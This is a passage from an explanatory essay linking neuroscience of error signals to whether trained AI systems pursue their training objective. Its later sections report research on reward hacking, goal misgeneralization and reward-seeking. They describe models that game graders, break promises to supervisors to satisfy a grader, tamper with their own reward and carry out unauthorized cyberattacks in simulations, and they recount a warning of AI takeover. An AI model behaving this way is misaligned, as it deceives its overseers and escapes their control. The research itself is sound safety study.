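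The theories also differ over what determines the speed of learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which mice heard a tone paired with sugar, either about once a minute or about once every ten minutes. The mice with frequent rewards needed 94 pairings on average to learn, while those with rare rewards needed only 8.8, so both groups needed about an hour and a half of training. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many pairings in the mice with rare rewards. The retrospective model explains this proportion naturally, whereas standard temporal difference models treat the learning rate as a number to fit. Making that number depend on the time between rewards would only accommodate the result.

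The teleportation experiment is strong evidence that some dopamine signals compare successive expectations. It is still unclear what those expectations are about, and the steadily growing response to sugar doesn't fit the usual answer.

### Dopamine as a learning rate

Even a signal that controls learning need not be an error. In most learning rules, the change in a synapse is an error multiplied by a learning rate. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that dopamine could supply the rate.

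Researchers trained mice to expect sweetened water after a tone. The mice got the water whatever they did, but they could collect it sooner if they started licking in advance. The researchers then roughly doubled the natural dopamine response at the moment of reward. In five mice they did this only on trials with early licking, and in six others only on trials without it. If dopamine were a positive error or a simple reinforcer, boosting it after early licking should have encouraged early licking. Instead, these mice licked early less than the mice boosted on the other trials.

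A mouse that already licks early can hardly improve, so any deviation tends to make it slower than expected. Suppose its average performance error is −0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1. Its tendency to lick then changes by −0.02. If extra dopamine doubles the learning rate, the change becomes −0.04 and early licking declines faster. If extra dopamine instead raised the error to +0.2, the change would be +0.02 and early licking would increase.

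When Coddington and colleagues used much stronger stimulation in four other mice, early licking did increase, as it would if dopamine were an error signal. Stimulation this strong is common in the field, so unnaturally large doses may account for some earlier evidence that dopamine acts as a positive error. Still, the groups were small, and the interpretation relies on performance errors inferred from licking. Their model also still needs an error signal, because it compares how quickly the mouse collects the water with how quickly it was expected to. Some other part of the brain would have to carry the result.

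### Errors for individual neurons

A single signal broadcast to many neurons is a poor guide to what each one should change. In the network with two weights in series, whether w₁ should rise depended on the sign of w₂. Neurons with opposite effects on behavior would likewise need opposite signals.

The cerebellum has wiring that could provide such signals. Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, each normally receive input from one climbing fiber, which comes from the brainstem. Around 1970, David Marr and James Albus proposed that climbing fibers guide learning in Purkinje cells. When a climbing fiber fires soon after a Purkinje cell's other inputs, the synapses that carried those inputs tend to weaken.

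In Searle's example of the vestibulo-ocular reflex, if the head turns 10 degrees to the right and the eyes turn only 8 degrees to the left, the image slips by 2 degrees. Climbing fibers respond to this slip, and over many head turns the reflex becomes stronger. The slip is an error signal in the ordinary engineering sense, and the reflex can improve without any neuron computing its average accuracy. But a climbing fiber fires only about once a second at rest, so one spike indicates little about the size of the error.

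An error signal can also be present without driving learning, so recording one is not enough to show that synapses change in response to it. *Gating of neural error signals during motor learning* (Kimpo, Raymond and colleagues, 2014) compared training that strengthens this reflex with training that weakens it. Climbing fibers responded robustly to errors in both cases, but their activity predicted changes on the next trial only when the reflex was getting stronger. Stimulating them could strengthen the reflex but not weaken it.

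Error signals are harder to find in the cerebral cortex, because researchers rarely know whether a given neuron should become more or less active for behavior to improve. In a study published in *Nature* in February 2026, Francioni, Harnett and colleagues solved this problem by deciding themselves which neurons had to become more active and which less. According to MIT, they used a brain–computer interface to connect 8 to 10 neurons in a mouse's brain to a visual display, and the mouse earned a sugary reward when the neurons changed in the chosen directions. Mice learned to control the neurons within a week.

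The researchers watched the neurons' cell bodies and their dendrites, the branches that receive input. The dendrites received opposite signals depending on whether the neuron had to increase or decrease its activity. When the researchers interfered with the dendrites to block these signals, the mice failed to learn. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence that neuron-specific teaching signals operate in the cortex.

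This is much better evidence than a correlation between brain activity and learning, because the researchers knew in advance which direction was right for each neuron. It doesn't show that the cortex uses backpropagation, since many other learning rules also need signals of opposite sign. Blocking activity in the dendrites could have disrupted something besides the teaching signal.

A separate study, *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata associated with action* (2026), supports a role for dendrites in learning from mistakes. It found that the uppermost branches of certain cortical neurons were strongly active when animals corrected a misdirected lick. Most of this activity came after the correction had begun, so it probably didn't cause the correction, but it could have changed synapses for next time. *Local processors* (2026), a review, describes how a dendrite might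 produce an error signal itself when input from higher brain areas, which arrives at the top of the neuron, doesn't match sensory input lower down. Each neuron would then have an error signal but no information about how well the animal was doing overall.

### Set-points

The body regulates some quantities so closely that we naturally say it has targets for them. When the blood becomes only one or two percent too concentrated, specialized neurons in and near the hypothalamus change their firing. The kidneys then retain water, and the person becomes thirsty. This may be the strongest case of a biological error signal, because these neurons respond to the regulated quantity itself and correct it whether or not a researcher has chosen it as a measure of success.

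Body temperature is a similar case, and fever is good evidence that its target belongs to the body. At the start of a fever, a person with a normal temperature of 37 degrees shivers and feels cold until it reaches perhaps 39. An observer who assumed the target was still 37 would predict sweating as the temperature rose.

Even so, the target need not exist as a number anywhere. Suppose one process heats the body in proportion to 40 − T, where T is body temperature, and another cools it in proportion to T − 34, with the same constant of proportionality. The two balance at 37 degrees, although neither contains the number 37 or measures the distance from it. Similarly, a cell could follow Oja's rule through two separate processes without representing an error.

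Regulating temperature or water is control without learning, as with the thermostat. But some neurons seem to regulate their own activity by changing their synapses. In 1998, Turrigiano and colleagues silenced cultured cortical neurons for two days, and the neurons' excitatory synapses became stronger, all by about the same factor. When they made the neurons overactive, the synapses became weaker. These changes look like responses to an error signal for a neuron's average activity, though they are little evidence of whether the animal's behavior improves.

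Set-points could also influence learning by determining what counts as a reward. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory of homeostatic reinforcement learning, a drink is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set-point, so the r in δ depends on the animal's state as well as on the drink. If an animal is 5 units short of water and drinks 3, its deficit falls to 2 and the reward is 3. If it has no deficit, the same drink takes it 3 units past the set-point and the reward is −3. Consistent with this theory, Dudhabhate and Costa report that making a particular reward less desirable to an animal immediately reduces the dopamine response to it.

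### Objectives that an agent makes for itself

In *Subjective functions*, the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman argues that people invent objectives. He gives the example of someone setting a record by visiting 46,495 pubs, which thirst can't account for. To explain how people choose their objectives, he proposes a higher-level objective that depends on the agent's own state. His main candidate is expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the errors an agent would encounter while pursuing a goal.

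Over two steps, this sum is δ₀ + γδ₁. If V̂ is the agent's current estimate of value, writing out both errors gives

r₀ + γV̂₁ − V̂₀ + γ(r₁ + γV̂₂ − V̂₁) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V̂₂ − V̂₀.

The estimate for the middle step cancels. Over many steps, only V − V̂ remains on average, which is the true value of pursuing the goal minus the agent's estimate at the start. Suppose a child can play a familiar game with a true value of 0.9, which she estimates correctly, or a new game worth 0.6, which she estimates at 0.2. The familiar game scores 0 and the new game scores 0.4, so she should choose the new game. Once she has mastered it, its score also falls to 0 and she moves on.

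In ordinary temporal difference learning, the prediction error δ corrects estimates, and the agent has no reason to seek it out. In Gershman's proposal, the agent also pursues goals because they will produce positive errors, so an error signal for one objective helps to define another. As evidence, he cites a gambling study in which recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were. He also cites an experiment in which young children who had to fetch a pencil usually took one within easy reach, while those who were told to play tended to choose pencils they had to jump for.

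The child doesn't know the new game's true value. She can't discover the extra 0.4 from her own estimate of 0.2, so she needs a separate way to predict where her estimates are too low. Gershman acknowledges that his framework is not yet a practical algorithm and that nobody has shown that dopamine helps cause the choice of goals.

These objectives, which Gershman calls subjective, depend on the agent's estimates. Those estimates are the same no matter who studies the agent, so the objectives aren't observer-relative in Searle's sense. Critics can still point out that the modeler has some freedom in drawing the boundary between agent and environment. As Gershman notes, a theorist can treat hunger as part of either one, and any model in which the agent chooses its own rewards can be rewritten as one with fixed rewards and more states.

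### What finding an error signal would establish

Unlike the variance in Oja's neuron, an error signal can cause synapses to change. But the objective itself still doesn't act on them. A burst of dopamine may strengthen a connection in the monkey's striatum, but the objective is the accuracy of all the monkey's estimates, which has no such effect.

The signal also doesn't determine the objective by itself. With the same errors, the darts player could end up compensating for either the mean or the median shift, depending on how she corrected her aim. So we have to know both what the signal carries and how synapses respond to it. To show that a signal carried the objective's value, researchers would have to find that it tracked performance even when performance was exactly as expected, and that learning depended on it. None of the dopamine, climbing-fiber or dendritic signals has met that standard.

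An error signal does give experimenters a way to intervene. Suppose an experimenter adds 0.4 to the monkey's error every time the juice arrives. The tone's value will now settle at 1.4, where the altered error is zero (1 + 0.4 − 1.4 = 0), even though the juice is still worth 1. This would show that learning follows the signal and not the reward. Defenders of implicit objectives would have to say that the experimenter has changed the monkey's objective, since changes in its synapses now improve the match to 1.4. Defenders of selected-effect functions could say that the objective is still accurate prediction, because that is why the mechanism evolved, and that the experimenter has made the monkey predict inaccurately. Recording more dopamine neurons wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the two sides already agree about what the neurons do.

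## Does a training objective become the goal of the trained AI system?

Engineers write down the training objective of an AI system, so nobody has to infer it from recordings. They can also print its value at every training step. It is much less clear whether the trained network pursues that objective, or pursues anything at all.

The answer may differ for the training process, the network and the deployed system. During training, a program runs the network, scores its outputs and adjusts its weights. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this process for large language models, the networks behind chatbots. The language model acts, and something outside it supplies the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers use people's judgments of answers to train a second network, the reward model, which then scores the language model's answers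 during further training. The objective is therefore located outside the language model.

The deployed system is the trained network plus whatever engineers build around it, such as instructions, memory and tools. Suppose a chatbot writes ten answers to every question, scores them with the reward model and shows the user the best one. This system computes the reward model's score and uses it to choose an answer, even if the language model inside it does neither.

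### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose a network chooses between actions A and B and has only two adjustable parameters, a and b. The probability that it chooses A is

p = eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ).

Both parameters start at zero, so the two actions are equally likely. The network happens to choose A and receives a reward of 1. A policy-gradient algorithm such as REINFORCE then changes the parameters in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward. If p is the probability of A, the slope of log p is 1 − p with respect to a and −(1 − p) with respect to b, or 0.5 and −0.5 here. With a learning rate of 0.1, a becomes 0.05, b becomes −0.05, and the probability of A rises from 0.50 to about 0.525.

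If only A ever earns a reward, the objective, which is the average reward, equals p. Averaged over the two actions the network might have taken, the first step is 0.1 times the gradient of p, so training does improve the objective. But the network now contains the numbers 0.05 and −0.05, not the reward of 1. It would contain the same two numbers if it had chosen B and received a reward of −1, so someone inspecting the parameters couldn't tell whether training had rewarded A or punished B. If the engineers stop training and then start rewarding B, the network will keep choosing A 52.5 percent of the time.

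### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose engineers reward a robot for putting trash in a can. When the reward arrives, the active computations are probably about trash, such as recognizing it and reaching for it, so the reward strengthens them. A computation like "do whatever brings reward" becomes stronger only if it was already influencing what the robot did. Turner therefore expected such agents to end up valuing things like clean floors, and not primarily the reward.

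Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness but didn't produce people who care mainly about it. Selection for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward during training. Turner adds that a robot that valued clean floors and understood its own training would have a reason to avoid its reward button, because pressing it would strengthen button-pressing without removing any trash.

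Turner is clearly right that nothing in the definition of reward makes it the network's goal. A reward is an event that changes parameters. Turner's argument is weaker on the empirical question of what agents come to value as a result.

### How a network could come to seek reward

Critics reply that a system that understands its situation can often earn more by aiming at the reward than by aiming at the task, because graders make mistakes. Suppose a network that writes programs can approach a problem in two ways. It can work out what the user needs, which earns an average reward of 0.8 because the automatic tests reject some correct programs. Or it can work out what the tests will accept, which always earns 1. If these are the two actions in the earlier example, and both start out equally likely, the average step raises the probability of aiming at the tests from 0.50 to 0.5025, and the next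 average step raises it again.

The time this takes depends heavily on how often the network aims at the tests to begin with. If p is now the probability of aiming at the tests, the gap between the two parameters grows by an average of 0.04p(1 − p) per step. A network that starts by aiming at the tests on one problem in ten needs about 330 steps to do so on half of them, while one that starts at one in a thousand needs about 25,000. If the network never aims at the tests, the probability stays at zero, because the algorithm can't reward an approach that the network doesn't take. Real networks are more complicated, since changing one computation also changes others that share its weights. The example supports Turner's claim that reward strengthens existing computations, but it also supports the critics, since even a rare habit of aiming at the tests will grow if it earns more reward.

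Language models probably know something about reward before reinforcement learning begins, because they have already learned from enormous amounts of text, including text about rewards and graders. Turner conceded in 2025 that the original argument had overlooked this, and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, though still not the usual result of training.

Whether reward becomes the goal also depends on the algorithm. Turner's essay is about policy gradients, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) cites the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. A planning system might predict the reward for each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. If it learns that a different action now earns the reward, it will switch to that action at once, without any change in how it chooses. An estimate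 of reward controls this system's behavior because its engineers built it that way.

Even where training favors caring about reward, it may favor other goals equally. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and requires no extra reasoning about how to reach further ends, but argues that these advantages also make several similar goals plausible. An earlier essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), estimates how strongly training favors a pattern of thought by how much influence the resulting actions give that pattern over the deployed system. A network that aims at reward does well by this measure, but so does one that seeks reward as a means to influence, and one with a mix of useful habits might too. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that networks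 that behave almost identically in training can behave very differently in deployment, and concedes that the model leaves out how a system's own reflection might change its motives.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that avoids some of this confusion. A model seeks reward to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior, so earning a lot of reward isn't enough. The definition covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It also allows the same model to seek reward when writing programs but not in ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during one model's training, and they think more training of this kind will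 make it more common.

### Christiano's warning about training for high scores

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He explained that in a takeover, AI systems pursue goals and people can no longer stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, argued that training gives AI systems an incentive to get high scores but doesn't teach them to help people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano also claimed that systems already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

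This warning doesn't depend on reward automatically becoming a system's goal. In the programming example, training favors passing the tests whether the network values high scores for their own sake, has learned a habit of passing tests, or passes them to get something else. In each case, people who judge the network by its scores will overestimate how helpful it is. A takeover would require much more, since a habit of passing tests wouldn't by itself lead a network to resist being turned off. Christiano's estimates also depend on factors that have little to do with objectives, such as how fast AI improves and whether laboratories can keep their models from being stolen.

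Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but that he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The programming example suggests one limit of better graders. If the tests accepted every correct program and nothing else, both approaches would earn a reward of 1, and training would no longer favor the one that aims at the tests. But it wouldn't favor the other one either, so a network that already aimed at the tests could keep doing so.

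### Why Hubinger and colleagues require a represented objective

If the training objective doesn't determine a network's goal, we need another way to identify it. Hubinger and colleagues look inside the network for a search guided by an explicitly represented objective, which they call the mesa-objective. Because this criterion concerns the network's internal workings, observers can't tell from behavior alone whether a system is an optimizer.

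Their main reason is that behavior is too permissive a test. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a system's behavior and infers an objective that the behavior would maximize, but such an objective exists for any system, even a bottle cap.

A represented objective, by contrast, should help predict what a system will do in new surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so training could produce an agent that searches for routes to doors or one that searches for routes to red things. Both would earn every reward in training. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, the first agent goes to the door and the second to the red object. Hubinger and colleagues worry about such cases because the second agent is still competent at planning its way around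 walls. An agent that had only memorized turns would more likely get lost.

Their definition excludes plants, which they say carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. It also excludes the program that finds the square root of two from the slope alone, because it never scores anything. It would also exclude a network that recognized good chess moves without comparing alternatives, even if the network won often. This seems too strict a definition of having a goal. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Their definition works better as a description of one kind of system that would be especially dangerous if its objective were wrong.

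### Three views of the brain, applied to a network

Richards and colleagues' framework came from work on artificial networks and fits them better than it fits brains. The objective, learning rule and architecture explain why a network has the weights it does, and engineers can test the explanation by changing the objective and training again. But once training stops, no learning rule is operating, so the framework doesn't imply that the network is still improving anything.

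On Searle's view, the training objective is an objective only relative to people who value a good score. In this case such people chose the score, so their attitudes are among the causes of the network's weights, much as investors' attitudes are among the causes of a rise in the dollar. But whether the maze agent heads for red things doesn't depend on what an observer values, since anyone can move the red object and see whether the agent follows it. Searle could still deny that a nonconscious network has purposes, but the agent would still end up beside the red object.

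A defender of selected-effect functions would ask which effect explains why the network has its present weights. The reward depended on reaching doors, not on redness, so by Shea's argument about frogs and flies, the agent's function is to reach doors. If the agent walks past a blue door to a red object, it achieves its goal but fails to perform its function. The most useful result of applying the historical view to AI is that a training objective can determine what a network is *for* without determining what it is trying to do.

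Garson's version also requires the parts to affect each other's survival. The two actions in the policy-gradient example meet this requirement because making A more likely makes B less likely, so A could acquire a function by displacing B.

### Two invalid inferences

A network trained on F does not necessarily pursue F. The food network's weights are (3, 1) because of F, but after training it only multiplies and adds. The agent that searches for red things does pursue something, but its engineers rewarded it for reaching doors. Training made the agent better at reaching doors, but that doesn't show that doors are its goal, because in those mazes it became better at reaching red things by exactly the same amount.

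The training objective is still evidence about the goal. Suppose that before training we thought there was a 30 percent chance that the agent would aim for doors, 30 percent that it would aim for red things, and 40 percent that it would have some goal that kept it away from the doors. If it then reaches the door in every maze, we can rule out the last possibility, and the other two rise to 50 percent each. So training on F can rule out many goals, but it doesn't help us choose among those that agree with F on the training examples. To choose between doors and red things, we would need to see the agent in a maze where the two are in different places.

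The second inference is that a network doesn't pursue F if nothing in it represents F. Here F is the average reward over all the training mazes. F rewards reaching doors, and an agent can search for a route to the door in front of it without representing that average.

A system can reach a door without representing it. Suppose there is food behind every door, and a robot with a smell sensor on each side always turns towards the stronger smell. In an open room, it will reach the door from almost any starting point and turn back if someone pushes it off course. It contains only an error signal, the difference between the two smells. Kenton and colleagues' test would count against calling this robot an agent, because it would drive away from the food if someone reversed its steering. A slightly better robot could adapt to that change by reversing its own steering whenever a turn made the smell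 weaker, still without representing doors or scoring its plans.

If a goal has to be represented to count as a goal, then a network that doesn't represent its training objective doesn't have that objective as a goal, by definition. But we can't use that conclusion to predict where the robot will go. It is also hard in practice to establish that a network doesn't represent its objective, since the representation could be spread over thousands of units, and researchers who looked in one place would miss it.

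Even if a network does represent F, it may not pursue F. A language model may be able to describe how graders score programs because it has read about them, just as it can describe the rules of a game it isn't playing. Højmark and colleagues therefore require that beliefs about the grader also guide what the model does.

### Where brains and trained networks differ

An animal carries much of its reward system with it. Its body makes food rewarding when it is hungry, and its neurons release the dopamine that changes its synapses. A language model is usually deployed without the loss or reward model that trained it. It may therefore have no reward to obtain, but its weights could still store a tendency to act as if someone were grading it. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may behave unpredictably when there is no grader, because the approval it was tracking no longer exists.

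Brains also keep learning, whereas engineers often fix a network's weights after training. Suppose the network that chooses A 52.5 percent of the time now earns a reward only for B. If its weights are fixed, it will choose A as often as before, but if it keeps learning by the same rule, its probability of choosing A will fall to 10 percent after about 70 more choices on average. But companies do retrain their models, and a language model can adapt to new information within a conversation without changing its weights.

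These differences make people a doubtful guide to what AI systems will value. Turner points out that people learn to care about many things besides reward, and critics answer that human brains do much more than reinforcement learning. Turner also allows that people want pleasure partly for its own sake, and guesses that most would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. But Turner admits not knowing how pleasure relates to reward prediction errors in the brain, so it isn't clear that such a choice is evidence about reward in the technical sense.

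In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) discuss a proposal to infer the brain's loss and reward functions from task-trained networks, inverse reinforcement learning and comparisons between species, and then use them to specify how AI systems should behave. They want to copy selectively, since people also wage war and favor their own group. But even a complete and correct list of the brain's objectives would be a list of *training* objectives. An artificial network with a different architecture and different experiences could score well on all of them and still learn goals that few people share.

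## What experiments show about the goals of trained AI systems

Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red doors was a thought experiment, but researchers soon trained real agents on tasks with the same ambiguity. The early agents, from 2021 on, were small networks that played video games. Most newer experiments use language models, which may represent the fact that something is grading them, so reward itself becomes a possible goal.

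### Agents that run past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent only for collecting the coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in new surroundings but appears to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded.

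An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it in many levels, so a high success rate doesn't necessarily show that the agent is seeking the coin. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it.

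*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) examined the internal states of agents trained on this game. The results suggest that these states don't represent the coin at all, even though getting the coin was exactly what the engineers wanted and rewarded. This makes sense because, in training, the coin gave the agent no information that the end of the level didn't also provide.

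Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably if 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. If an agent that ignores the coin still bumped into it in half of those levels, it would miss the coin in one level out of 100, and its average reward would be 9.9 instead of 10. A difference of about this size was apparently enough for training to favor agents that look for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then collect coins anywhere.

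Other proxies are more persistent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. When they placed the cheese at random in a region near the corner during training, the agent still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though this reduced its reward.

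In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The training reward fits the goal of reaching yellow objects and the goal of reaching lines equally well, so it would be odd to call this choice a mistake unless the engineers had already decided that shape mattered more than color. The network's preference for color must come from its architecture, its learning rule or the images it saw.

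A means to the reward can also become a goal. In another maze, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When Langosco and colleagues instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

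### Whether running right is a goal

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it, the agent kept moving right and passed through.

This was surprising because the agent's training algorithm uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates guide changes to the actor, much as V helps to determine the error in temporal difference learning. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. If the actor had been trying to keep these estimates high, it would have stayed at the wall. So part of the system estimated future reward, but the agent didn't act to make that estimate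 high.

Whether moving right is a goal or a reaction is less clear. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two using a method from Orseau and colleagues, which compares how well an agent's path fits a goal with how well it fits a rule for reacting. They tested it in a simple grid where any square could be the goal. When an agent walked to the place where its target used to be, the method gave a 99.99 percent probability that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7 percent for an agent that had memorized a single route and got stuck after starting somewhere else. The method can therefore distinguish a competent agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one, at least in a grid. Games like CoinRun have too many possible goals for the calculation to be practical.

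These experiments show that "it moves right" predicts a trained agent's behavior better than "it wants coins" does. None of them shows that an agent searches for actions that score well on an internal objective, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires, and Langosco and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

### Gradient steps inside a transformer

Around the same time, other researchers found something that looks more like internal optimization. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn from examples in its input without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given the pairs 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, followed by 4, it may answer 12.

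*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) explains how this could work for simple regression tasks. Suppose we fit the line y = wx to the two examples by reducing the average of ½(y − wx)². If w starts at zero, one gradient step with a learning rate of η sets w to η times the average of xy. For a new input x′, the prediction is therefore

η × the average of y(xx′).

A simplified attention layer computes a sum of this form. Attention is how a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. Here the layer multiplies the new input by each example's input and weights that example's output by the product.

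With η at 0.2 and a new input of 4, the products are 4 and 8. The weighted outputs are 12 and 48, and multiplying their average, 30, by η gives a prediction of 6. A gradient step would set w to 1.5, which also gives 6. The errors on the two examples are now 1.5 and 3. If a second layer does the same calculation with these errors, it raises the prediction by 3, to 9. The loss that corresponds to these predictions falls from 11.25 to about 2.8 and then to about 0.7, but no part of the network holds these loss values.

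This shows that a transformer can take gradient steps, but training may not produce one that does. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* therefore also examines networks trained on simple regression, and finds strong evidence that they use gradient descent, with deeper networks using an accelerated version. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also compares what the architecture can do with what training produces. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix, which amounts to choosing a different measure of distance.

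*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method instead of gradient descent. Such a method uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In the example, the slope at w = 0 has size 7.5 and the curvature is 2.5, so dividing 7.5 by 2.5 gives the correct answer, w = 3, in one step. Researchers can test these proposals by comparing the network's predictions after each layer. But the dispute is about the learning rule, since all of these methods reduce the same squared error.

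Low squared error is an implicit objective of the network's computation, like the output variance in Oja's neuron, but calling it a goal seems to add nothing to a description of the algorithm. The network does adapt, fitting a new line when it is given new examples. But it only produces a number, and we have no reason to think that it would act in any other way to lower the loss, for instance by steering a conversation towards examples that are easier to fit. Hubinger and colleagues' definition would also exclude the network, because it never scores one value of w against another. These experiments used small networks and regression problems, so they are limited evidence about how a large language model learns from a prompt.

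### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Whenever a grader rewards helpfulness, a language model whose goal is to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one whose goal is to help its users. To distinguish these goals, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader.

Researchers generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing an automatic grader that rewards one style of code and a community of users who prefer another. For example, a Python program can build the same list with either a compact expression called a comprehension or an explicit loop. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote programs. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent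 of the time and the second 30 percent, the difference of 50 percentage points measures how much the model favors the grader's style over the users'.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognize this as a test. Højmark and colleagues first tried another simpler design, describing only the grader's preference, but models assumed that everyone shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too.

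To check the method, researchers applied it to three models, which they had trained to please a grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on average, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

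Højmark and colleagues then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and left out safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of those three. This is good evidence of reward-seeking because choices such as single or double quotation marks don't affect whether a program works, so neither a habit of cheating nor a desire to finish the task would explain why the model chose the option the grader favored.

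They also tested honesty. A supervisor made the model promise not to use a certain editing tool, but the model could complete the task only by using it. Late in training, the model broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion and the leadership wanted honesty. When the preferences were swapped, it broke the promise only 9 percent of the time. Earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Late in training, the model's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

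In 2025 Marks and colleagues used similar documents, about what reward models prefer, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. According to Højmark and colleagues, the models generalized to behave in line with those preferences. We wouldn't expect this from a fixed habit, since describing someone's preferences doesn't reward any particular action.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in other ways. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the work on a different model, the open model Olmo 3. The study compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and didn't find the effect. Olmo may not have learned to seek reward. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make their method work, and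 they warn that when it finds nothing in a new model, the method may be at fault.

### What models learn from flawed rewards

If training rewards cheating, a network could learn only that particular cheat or something more general. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks where editing the test files earned a reward. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents used in the experiment never mentioned editing test files, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned to satisfy graders in general.

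The effects can spread beyond programming. Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) as evidence that training on open cheating makes models misbehave in situations unlike those in training. Telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable weakens the effect but doesn't always prevent it.

That last finding suggests that a model may learn different lessons from the same action and reward, depending on whether the engineers permitted the action. To predict what a language model will come to pursue, we therefore need to know both which actions were rewarded and how the model understood them.

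In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic studied the problem at a larger scale by training a model about the size of its Claude Opus models on 80 environments from its production training that it knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward. But the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode (the task it was working on). This is a narrower goal than the lasting desire for reward that people sometimes imagine. However, the researchers describe the model as pursuing both "reward" and "task success", and it could achieve one without the other.

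### Signals of reward inside language models

Behavior is indirect evidence of what a network represents, so some researchers look for representations of reward in its internal activity. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of "value neurons" whose activity encodes the expected reward at the current point in the model's answer.

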